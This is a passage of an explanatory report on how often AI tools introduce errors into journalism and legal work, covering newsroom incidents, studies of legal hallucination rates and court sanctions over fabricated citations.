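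McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and the Sacramento Bee, uses an AI tool called the "Content Scaling Agent" to turn published stories into new versions for different audiences, and it deliberately puts reporters' names on them. Unions at three of its papers have filed grievances, according to Straight Arrow News' *These newspapers are using reporters’ names on AI-written articles*. The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026) reports a similar dispute that began in October 2026, when journalists at two Ohio papers owned by USA Today Co. demanded that the company remove their names from stories involving its AI tool.

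McClatchy's rules require the original reporters to review each rewrite. In April 2026 the Bee used the tool for a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers, and the reporters missed the error in their review, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The Bee later removed the line without publishing a correction. McClatchy described the problem as unclear attribution among four anonymous witnesses and said its journalists had confirmed the article was factual.

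This case is more worrying than the false quotations in one respect, because the people best placed to catch the error did look at the text. CJR suggests that the tool gave them the extra work of checking for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

### What happened to the journalists

Ars Technica fired Edwards. The New York Times said Preston would not write for it again, and King Features stopped working with Buscaglia. Mediaite, a media news site, suspended Colby Hall after his newsletter ran made-up and misattributed quotations, according to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*. There seem to be no reports of a penalty for Stevis-Gridneff or Tshuà.

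Cyca argues that publications drop freelancers because it is an easy way to show they have standards without examining their own processes. The two Times cases fit her argument, but Edwards was a senior staff member and still lost his job. With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether status matters more than factors such as how angry readers were.

On 12 May, eleven days after correcting an article by its own bureau chief, the Times reminded freelance contributors that they must not submit AI-generated material. It told CJR that the message was unrelated to recent events.

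### Why a list of incidents can't give an error rate

Press Gazette's tracker is useful for learning how AI errors get into print, but not how often. The number of known incidents depends on three things:

known incidents = AI-assisted stories × share with an error × share of those errors that come to light

A list of known errors gives a count, not an error rate. Suppose there were 100 known errors among the roughly 17,000 articles in which Russell and colleagues' newspaper audit detected AI text, and that no article contained more than one error. If those were all the errors, the error rate would be 0.6%. If they were only one in twenty of the errors, it would be nearly 12%. Nobody knows how many known errors there are in these articles or what share of all the errors they represent.

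The errors that come to light are also unusual. Shambaugh recognised that the words weren't his, and a reader could search Poilievre's public speeches. Readers are much less likely to notice and report a wrong figure in a story about a sewer budget. Large outlets have more readers to notice mistakes, but the newspaper audit found far more AI text at small papers, so a list of known errors probably overstates the share at famous titles. It will also miss most errors that outlets quietly remove, as the Bee did.

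It can also be unclear whether AI caused an error. Hall said he used AI only in a limited way, and that he had put his own misreading into a spreadsheet of sourcing notes. That may well be true, since reporters invented quotations long before language models existed. Jayson Blair, for example, left the New York Times in 2003 after doing so regularly.

Vandermeersch's newsletter is one of the few incidents with a known error rate, because the investigation covered all 53 posts. Of these, 15 (28%) contained false quotations. The rate comes from one enthusiastic user who didn't check his quotations, so it is weak evidence about other journalists.

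### The Washington Post's podcast tests

The best figures for a newsroom's own AI product come from internal tests of the Washington Post's "Your Personal Podcast", which turns the paper's journalism into audio tailored to each listener. Testers marked each script as publishable or not. Drawing on a readout of the internal review, Tani (2025) reports in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing. Tani does not name the model or give the number of scripts.

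These figures probably overstate the rate of factual error. The Post told testers to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, and one bad sentence could be enough to fail a whole script. If a script had 30 sentences and problems were independent of each other, failure rates of 68% and 84% would mean that about 4% and 6% of sentences had a problem. The published results also include no human baseline, such as scripts by Post journalists marked blind by the same testers.

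Still, staff described serious problems after the launch, including fabricated and misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's view as the paper's own position. Semafor's *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* reports that one staff member objected to the lack of human oversight.

The internal review had concluded that further small prompt changes were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning of possible errors, and the Post did so in December 2025. After staff protested, the Post said it would continue, as TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* reports. It argued that the product was still a beta, a public trial version. Calling the podcasts a beta does not correct any misquotations in them, although public trials are a reasonable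 way to develop most software.

The Daily Beast had similar trouble with a much smaller product. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that the outlet tried using AI to write 150-word news summaries, with safeguards it considered adequate, and an error still got through.

### Nine minutes a story

One writer, who appears to use AI heavily, now produces nearly all the daily website reporting for the business site Quartz. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under this writer's name on 8 October 2026, and estimated the output at about 20,000 words a day. The articles cover subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and most are rewrites from other sources.

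Assuming an eight-hour day:

480 minutes / 52 articles ≈ 9.2 minutes per article

Each article would average about 385 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read once at 240 words a minute. That leaves under eight minutes to choose the subject, read the source, run the tool, correct the draft and publish it. A twelve-hour day would allow nearly 14 minutes per article. Neither schedule leaves much time to check every name, number and quotation against the source, let alone call anyone.

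None of this shows that the articles are wrong, and there seems to be no published error rate for them. But Quartz publishes so many that if just 2% contained a serious error, it would publish about one such article a day.

### Where AI-assisted reporting has worked

AI is safest when its output is a lead that a reporter then investigates. Cleveland.com has a tool that scans transcripts of school board meetings for possible news. It alerted a reporter, Hannah Drown, to overcrowding at a high school, and she reported and wrote the story herself. According to The Spokesman-Review's reprint, this led to a longer feature about rapid growth in a small farming community. If the tool had been wrong, she would have lost some time, but readers would not have seen the mistake. The main risk is that the tool overlooks something important in a meeting no reporter attended, though the paper would probably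 have missed that without the tool too.

Routine stories built on structured data are another established use. The Associated Press uses AI for corporate earnings reports and sports box scores, according to Straight Arrow News. An editor can check each number in these stories against the data. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, says AI has helped investigative reporters gather and analyse data, but that its value for writing in-depth news stories is unproven.

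Cleveland.com's rewrite desk is a harder case because AI writes the text that readers see. Reporters send in their notes and quotations, a tool based on ChatGPT turns them into a draft, and an editor and the reporter check it. Because the reporter gathered the material, she is well placed to spot anything the tool made up. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR in February 2026 that the arrangement frees up an extra day a week for reporting in the field, and that no AI errors had been published.

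The desk was only about six weeks old at that point, and an editor can count only the errors that someone has found. Four current and former journalists at the paper said that its growing reliance on AI had hurt quality and morale, and one said the AI stories had minimal guardrails, which Quinn disputed. Quinn also said that reporters covering three suburban counties must now file four stories a day with AI's help. That allows two hours per story in an eight-hour day, though some stories are simple rewrites of press releases. The Quartz writer has far less time per story, but these reporters must also fit in the interviews and visits to mayors and police chiefs that AI was meant to free up time for.

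## How often do AI systems get the law wrong?

The evidence on AI-written news copy is mostly a list of incidents. Legal work has been studied in controlled tests, but their error rates range from 0.1% to 88%. The models have improved since the first tests, and the researchers set different tasks and counted different things as errors.

### What models remember about case law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024). They asked four models direct questions about a random sample of 5,000 cases from each level of the American federal courts (the district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court). The models had to answer without looking anything up. GPT-4 gave a false answer 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between.

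The easier tasks were to say whether a case existed, which court decided it or who wrote the majority opinion. Harder ones were to provide a quotation or say whether the court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision. The 58% and 88% figures come from the nine of the 14 tasks for which the researchers could compare answers with existing case records. Refusals to answer did not count as errors.

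The other five tasks had no answer key. One was to state a case's central holding, the legal rule that the case stands for. Dahl and colleagues put each question to a model twice, with some randomness switched on, and counted an error if the two answers contradicted each other, since both couldn't be true. This method gives only a minimum error rate because it misses mistakes that the model repeats. For central holdings, the minimum was 63%.

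Most of the sampled cases were obscure. All four models did better on Supreme Court cases than on district court cases, and for three of them error rates fell sharply for the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. A lawyer asking GPT-4 about landmark precedents would therefore have seen an error rate below 58%, while someone with an ordinary district court dispute would probably have seen a higher one.

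The researchers also asked questions with a false premise, such as what year the Supreme Court overruled a case it has never overruled. The models often supplied a year. Llama 2 made this mistake much less often than the others, but partly because it tended to deny that real cases and judges existed.

### Research tools that look up the law

Legal publishers promoted retrieval-augmented generation as the solution to hallucination, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, between March and May 2024. They registered the questions before running them, so they could not pick only questions the tools got wrong.

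Eighty questions covered general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points.

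| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is the hallucinated share divided by the sum of the accurate and hallucinated shares. It shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucinated share of 17% only because it left most questions unanswered or unsourced.

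Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219. If errors were spread evenly through the text, cutting Westlaw's answers to Lexis's length would lower its error rate from 33% to about 22%. So length probably explains much, but not all, of the gap in error rates.

GPT-4 without a database hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But many of the remaining errors were harder to spot than an invented case because they involved real sources. Westlaw's tool attributed to the Supreme Court a rule about repaying fraudulent loans that the Court had rejected in the cited case, and in another answer it presented a defendant company's promise as the court's ruling. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI supplied a case by someone else, which was consistent with its advertising only in the narrow sense that the case was real.

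Whether an answer misreads a case is partly a matter of judgement. A fourth person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them, which is respectable for legal work but still leaves seven disagreements. With only 202 questions, chance could move each tool's rate by 5 or 6 percentage points in either direction.

These products have changed since, so LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the results. It also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The lawyer apparently used the tool after August 2025. This case shows that errors still happen, but a single brief can't be used to estimate how often.

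### Fabricated citations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how fabrication has changed over time. The researchers gave eight generations of ChatGPT models, from late 2023 to late 2025, the same 92 prompts for legal documents similar to those in which courts had already found AI-generated citations. Each model had been the default for free users at the time, so it was the one a self-represented litigant was most likely to use.

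The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up each one in CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions, and in Westlaw. A citation counted as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. For example, one citation named "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" but gave the volume and page number of Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

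The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates are per citation, not per document, and they are minimums because they don't count real cases cited for something they don't support.

The rise is probably real, though GPT-5.1 still fabricated only about a quarter as often as GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues put the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap between GPT-5.1 and the best of the other models at 0.1%. Choosing the best model for comparison makes a chance difference look more significant than it is, but the probability would stay under 3% even after a correction for all 28 possible pairs of models.

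It is less clear why GPT-5.1 did worse. Citing a wider range of cases can't explain it, because GPT-4o ranged most widely and had the lowest error rate. One would expect a model that ranges more widely to make more mistakes, since obscure cases are harder to reproduce correctly. The GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while GPT-4o cited much less famous ones, with a median as low as 105.

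Newer models also put more citations into each document. A model that cites ten authorities when two are enough may resort to cases it can't reproduce reliably, though the experiment did not test this.

The way models are scored is a more general reason not to expect fabrication to disappear as they improve. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers usually score models on how many questions they get right. A guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does, so training favours guessing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) applies this argument to law. The argument helps explain why the fabrication rate hasn't reached zero, but not why it rose between two particular models.

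### From one citation to a whole document

A court sees a whole brief, and one fabricated case can be enough to discredit it. If errors are independent, the formula that showed why long chatbot answers about the news fail more often, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the risk of at least one fabricated citation in a document. Here p is the rate per citation and n the number of citations. With the rates from Liu and colleagues, the results are:

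| Citations in the document | GPT-4o at its best (1.23%) | GPT-5.1 (6.57%) | GPT-3.5 (about 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 29% | 76% |
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 39% | 93% | Over 99% |

An error rate that looks tolerable for a single citation is a serious problem for a 20-citation brief, because each added citation raises the chance that at least one is wrong. At GPT-4o's error rate, going from 10 citations to 40 more than triples that chance.

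The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A brief on an unusual point of law probably attracts several fabrications, while one on a familiar point may have none. Clustering of this kind leaves the average number of false citations unchanged, at 20 × 0.0657 ≈ 1.3 per document for GPT-5.1, but concentrates them in fewer documents:

share of documents affected = average false citations per document / average number in an affected document

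The 74% in the table assumes that errors are independent, in which case an affected document contains about 1.8 false citations on average. If the average were four, the share of affected documents would fall to about 33%. In the most extreme case, where each document's citations are either all real or all false, it would be 6.57%. Liu and colleagues' main results don't include a rate per document, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range. If false citations are clustered in fewer documents, they should be easier to catch, since a checker who samples a few citations from a badly affected brief is more likely to find a false one.

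All these figures describe unchecked drafts. They leave out real cases that the drafts misdescribe, so the overall risk of error is higher.

### When no case fits

In a paper of October 2026, Demir tested more recent models for a related weakness. Lawyers often look for a precedent that doesn't exist, and a good research assistant should then report finding none. Demir used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but has a gap where the judge described its holding, and the model has to choose the right description from five. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to every passage, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 passages he replaced the right description with a similar one from another case.

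When none of the holdings was right, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked one 38% of the time. This was the lowest rate among the six text-generating models, which also included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The much older GPT-4o mini had the highest, at 86%. Choosing at random among the six options, one of which was to decline, would give 83%, so GPT-4o mini declined slightly less often than random guessing would. On the original version of the test, where the right answer is always available, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88%.

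More caution also means more missed answers. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding only 30% of the time. But it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the passages that did have a right answer, compared with under 8% for every text-generating model. In legal research, picking a wrong holding is usually worse than missing the right one, because a wrong case can end up in a filing, while a missed one may only require another search.

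These results don't update the 6.57% figure, because the models chose from a list and could not invent a case. Most of them were also cheap models, which Demir ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so a flagship model at a higher setting might do considerably better.

### How lawyers do on the same questions

Unlike the tests described so far, Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research included a human baseline. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at an American firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI. The lawyers scored 69%, and the four AI products scored between 74% and 78%.

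These scores are not the share of questions answered correctly. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer, without being told who or what had written it, on three criteria:

score = 50% accuracy + 40% authoritativeness + 10% appropriateness

Accuracy and authoritativeness, which concerns the quality of the cited sources, each had a scale from 0 to 3. Appropriateness, which covers clarity and presentation, ran from 0 to 2. Consider an answer that reaches the right conclusion with minor errors, cites valid but second-best sources, and reads well. It would earn 2 points on each criterion:

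0.5 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 2/2 = 70%

An average of 69% could come from work that is nearly always usable or from a mixture of excellent and worthless answers. The lawyers had fewer zeros than the AI products, which suggests that their work was closer to being consistently usable. For someone who has to rely on a single answer, avoiding zeros may matter more than a higher average.

The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were brief. The graders used reference answers written by large law firms, and a short answer could lose points for omitting something in the reference. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations, the lawyers gave little detail on the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products explained them at length and scored 80% to 100%. The omission might matter less to a busy partner than it did to the graders,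 but a client running a trade association could well need to know the exceptions.

The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals attributes this to their deeper understanding of context, comparisons between jurisdictions and judgement in combining sources. One question concerned remedies under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised from the vocabulary that it was about securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some treated it as a question about real estate or missed the right part of the code.

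The reported margins are confusing. Vals states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, they did so by 9. If the lawyers won the other 50, the AI products would be 21 points ahead overall:

(150 × 31 − 50 × 9) / 200 = 21

The actual lead was 5 to 9 points, so the 31-point margin overstates how far ahead AI was. Vals may have got the 31-point figure by comparing the lawyers with the best AI answer to each question.

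The choice of products is a bigger problem. Neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis appears in the results. Vals lets companies withdraw before publication, and according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published scores overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

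Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology news site, adds that the lawyers had little incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. That seems a fair objection, although much real research happens under similar conditions. More importantly, as Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, pointed out, it did not test research for court filings, where the best-known failures have occurred.

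The Vals results make it hard to argue that AI research is generally worse than a lawyer's, but they don't show how often lawyers working without AI cite cases that don't exist. Liu and colleagues describe such fabrications as rare but not unknown before language models. They also found several citation errors in older briefs to state supreme courts, so human work isn't a perfect standard.

### The same answers, two error rates

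The lowest error rate, 0.1%, comes from a study in which the highest rate for the same text was 21%. In *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, Ovcharov (2026) asked four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon Nova Pro, 100 questions each about Ukrainian law. A program extracted every reference to a statute from the 400 answers and treated it as ungrounded if it was missing from a database of statutes cited in Ukrainian court decisions.

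Between 15% and 21% of each model's references appeared to be fabricated when checked against an early version of the database, which was built from about 467,000 citation records. Ten weeks later, the database had grown to 331 million records, and the apparent rate for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. The ranking of the models also changed.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If a share f of the references are truly fabricated, and the database lacks a share m of the real ones, the program will report:

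reported rate = f + (1 − f) × m

With 0.5% of references fabricated and 17% of real ones missing from the database, the reported fabrication rate is 17.4%, nearly all of it due to the missing entries. Ovcharov confirmed this by looking up the 54 references that the early version had flagged, all of which were real.

The full database flagged four references. Two were to articles numbered beyond the end of their code, and one was to a real article that no court had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may be to a repealed provision. With so few errors left, he also could not reliably distinguish any two models by error rate.

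Ovcharov works for a Ukrainian legal AI company, and the paper corrects his earlier version, which had taken the 15% to 21% at face value. His low figures don't apply to American case law, because articles of a code are numbered in sequence and a model that guesses a number will often name a real article, whereas a guessed case name, volume and page almost never match a real case. Gaps in the database are also probably a smaller problem for the ChatGPT experiment, since Liu and colleagues checked against Westlaw as well as a free collection.

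These measurements are easy to mix up. Ovcharov's paper, for example, describes the 17% to 33% from Magesh and colleagues as a rate of fabricated citations, but it is the share of answers with any false statement or unsupported citation. Most of those answers may have cited only real cases.

### Real law that doesn't apply

A complete database can show whether a source exists, but not whether it supports the claim. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. An AI system might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the appellate rules. That rule does set a 30-day limit for appeals, but the next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who got this answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

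A check of the citation alone would pass that answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore propose judging each important claim together with its source and the facts of the case. The source must exist, support the claim, and apply to the place, date and stage of the proceedings. It must also carry the authority that the answer gives it. A judge's dissenting opinion, for example, is a real source but is not the law.

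Their proposal would produce more meaningful error rates, but it would take a lot of work because someone with legal training has to review every claim. Reasonable lawyers will also sometimes disagree about whether a case supports an argument. So far the researchers have tried the method only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so it has not produced an error rate for any model.

The gap could be large, judging by a check that Liu and colleagues made for another purpose. They compared 300 model-written case holdings from Dahl and colleagues' data with the actual opinions. All the cases were real, but 258 of the holdings were wrong. The 300 may not be typical, because the models are old and the researchers wanted examples of misrepresentation.

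### Questions from people without a lawyer

Nearly all of these tests used questions that people with legal training had written or tidied up. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that the results are therefore an upper limit on how well AI serves people who represent themselves. These people often bury the important facts in a long story, leave some out, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. About three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer.

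Lou and Shin cite research on language models in general, which found that when a prompt left out necessary information, models silently assumed a value and answered anyway 41% of the time. In their own small experiment, they rewrote multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark to resemble the way untrained people write, and three models performed worse.

The Vals question about the "sponsor" and the "broker" was ambiguous, and the lawyers did well because they could work out what the person asking must have meant. A self-represented litigant who gets an answer about real estate may not realize that the question was misread.

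## What do court records show about false citations in filings?

Some people check drafts before they file them, so the error rate of drafts doesn't show how many false citations reach a court. The fullest public record of those that do is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has compiled since 2023. According to Demir, it listed 2,203 court matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

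### What gets into the database

Each entry is a court or tribunal decision that finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, and that discusses the AI use in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions. Many entries involve citations to cases that don't exist. Others involve false quotations, invented exhibits or misgrounded citations. Demir counts 933 matters, or 42%, in which a filing cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

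In most entries, nobody has established which tool was at fault. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, Charlotin lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 39, which seems to mean that the court inferred AI use from the errors. That inference is fairly safe when a brief cites six cases that don't exist, but weaker when the only error is a misdescribed case, since lawyers misdescribed cases long before language models existed.

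Charlotin asks readers to send decisions for his list, and many entries credit a contributor by name. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) therefore warns that the list can't be definitive. In June 2026, 1,116 of the list's 1,600 examples came from the United States and 173 from Canada, which may partly reflect where the contributors look. Charlotin markets an automated citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but he links to court orders that anyone can read.

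The database gives a count, not a rate, for much the same reason as Press Gazette's list of newsroom errors. A false citation becomes an entry only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it and the decision reaches Charlotin. He told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases (carried by MPR News, 2025). Even the known cases are hard to count. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in early June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for unverifiable citations and Westlaw had flagged 797. A rate would also require the number of filings drafted with AI, which nobody has.

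Detecting false citations often depends on the opposing party. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a dispute over which medicines a military health plan covers, the claimant pointed out that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented cases. The court checked and confirmed this. If he had trusted the quotations, the case might never have been included in any list of filings with false citations.

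### Why most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer

Self-represented litigants account for about 60% of the 1,058 American cases and lawyers for about 40%. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn found nearly the same split in a copy of the database from October 2025, with 160 cases involving self-represented litigants (58%) and 114 involving lawyers (42%).

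Pfefferkorn's explanation is that most people can't afford a lawyer, so they use free or cheap AI tools. People without lawyers also have trouble finding the errors because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent a case. Lou and Shin suspect that AI also hallucinates more often when these litigants use lay wording or have mistaken ideas about the law, but they have no error rate from real users.

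Fabricated citations from self-represented litigants are probably also caught more often, because the opposing side often has a lawyer who can look up every case in minutes. The 60% therefore doesn't show that a self-represented litigant who uses AI is more likely to file a false citation than a lawyer who uses it.

Of the 129 firms and government offices in Pfefferkorn's figures on lawyers, half were solo practices, another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two were firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. These figures also need careful reading because, as she notes, small firms dominate the American profession. Small firms may well be at higher risk, since their lawyers have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake and some have poorer access to research databases, but the count alone can't show how much higher the risk is.

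Only 34 of the 114 cases involving lawyers named the AI tool used. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT, compared with six for Westlaw's AI tools and three for Lexis's. The Straits Times reports that the database suggests specialist tools are more reliable. They probably are, but a list of incidents can't show that without figures for how many lawyers use each tool.

### Who answers for a false citation?

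Mata v. Avianca, a New York case from June 2023, set the pattern for later cases. Lawyers with limited access to federal case law used ChatGPT to oppose a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly for failing to check the citations and partly for continuing to defend them. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

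In England, a lawyer's liability didn't depend on proof that AI was involved. Frederick Ayinde's lawyers cited five fake authorities in his claim against Haringey council, and there was no accepted explanation of where they came from (Regan, 2025, *The insider*). The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with this case alongside one in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's AI research. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. The hearing focused on whether to start contempt proceedings (Kingsley Napley, 2025, *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review*). The court decided not to, but referred the lawyers to their regulators.

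The next two cases, both from American federal appeals courts, make a useful comparison because one lawyer was evasive and the other was frank.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations in a reply brief by Heather Hersh, along with five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact. Hersh's firm was appealing against sanctions on one of her colleagues, and many of the invented quotations were about when courts may punish lawyers. Hersh first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and didn't mention AI. The court searched the case summaries in the free databases she named and found none of the quotations. When asked directly, she said she had used AI only to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs, but the court did not believe her. It fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably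 have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

Steven Howe, the lawyer in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), was the frank one. This is the CoCounsel case that showed errors persisting in specialist legal tools. A court had appointed Howe, at public expense, to appeal a drug-trafficking defendant's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, and Howe spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found that the cited sources were all real, but that three quotations appeared in none of them. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

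Howe admitted all of this promptly and had no disciplinary record in 40 years of practice. The judges gave him credit for both but still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. They wrote that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", including tools from trusted legal publishers.

Farris isn't the only such case. In May 2026, a federal court in Indiana fined a lawyer $2,000 over two fabricated cases. Charlotin lists the tool as Fastcase, a legal research service. Demir cites an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

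A brief in a New Mexico murder appeal contained invented evidence rather than invented law. Oscar Renee Sandoval was serving a life sentence for killing the mother of his children. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, uploaded a computer-generated transcript and other case materials to ChatGPT, expecting "a bulletproof summary". According to Mint, the resulting brief included fake police testimony and statements from witnesses who didn't exist, including a description of the shooter's clothes. In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to a disciplinary board. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he was remorseful, but the court found that he had shown a lack of remorse and little concern for his client.

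A citation checker would not have caught the false statements, because they were about what people had said at the trial. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record. The journalists who published invented quotations had also failed to do this kind of check.

In all these cases, the person who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool or assistant produced it. Candour affects the penalty, but less predictably than the judges' remarks suggest. Howe lost his fee and his client despite being frank, while Hersh, who was evasive, paid $2,500. Kegler Brown, a law firm that compared the responses, notes that courts agree on the principle but differ on the consequences. In Farris it mattered that an indigent defendant depended on a publicly funded lawyer.

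Other outcomes are harder to reconcile. On 21 May 2026, a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer for six months over four false quotations from ChatGPT. The same day, a federal court in California did not sanction a lawyer over three cases that ChatGPT had fabricated. The courts may have had good reasons for the difference, but a lawyer who read only the database would struggle to predict the penalty for a given mistake.

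### Who bears the cost?

False citations first cost the opposing party money, since its lawyers have to look for cases that don't exist and then explain the problem to the judge. A fine doesn't reimburse that party. Hersh's $2,500 went to the court, not to Experian or the lender on the other side. Some judges do order the offending party to pay the opponent's costs. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a self-represented litigant had to pay what Amazon spent responding to his fabricated citations. Judges also increasingly expect opponents to catch the errors. An ABA Journal report from June 2026, reposted by Currier (2026), describes courts "coming down on 'non-offending counsel'" in hallucination cases.

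False citations take court time away from other litigants and can also corrupt the legal record. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a judge who complained of spending excessive time on fabricated citations at the expense of people who wait years for a decision. When Judge Castel attached one of the fake Mata opinions to his order as a warning, Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its full text into their databases, with working links to its citations. UNC Law Library reports that the companies fixed this within days.

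False citations can seriously harm clients who did nothing wrong. Farris's appeal had to start again with a new lawyer and new briefs. Sandoval also needed a new lawyer, and his appeal was still pending. But a client with a good case may still win. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a motion that a lawyer had written with the AI assistant Claude. A law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, and the lawyer had simply asked Claude to fix them. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion.

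Self-represented litigants are responsible for their own filings and have no law licence to lose, so the penalty falls on their case. The database's entries from late May 2026 include a Canadian litigant whose written argument the court removed from the record, and a Florida litigant who may now file only through a lawyer. That order may end the case for someone who can't afford a lawyer. As early as June 2023, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees. The short entry doesn't show how much the two fabricated cases contributed to the dismissal.

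### Have the courts' remedies worked?

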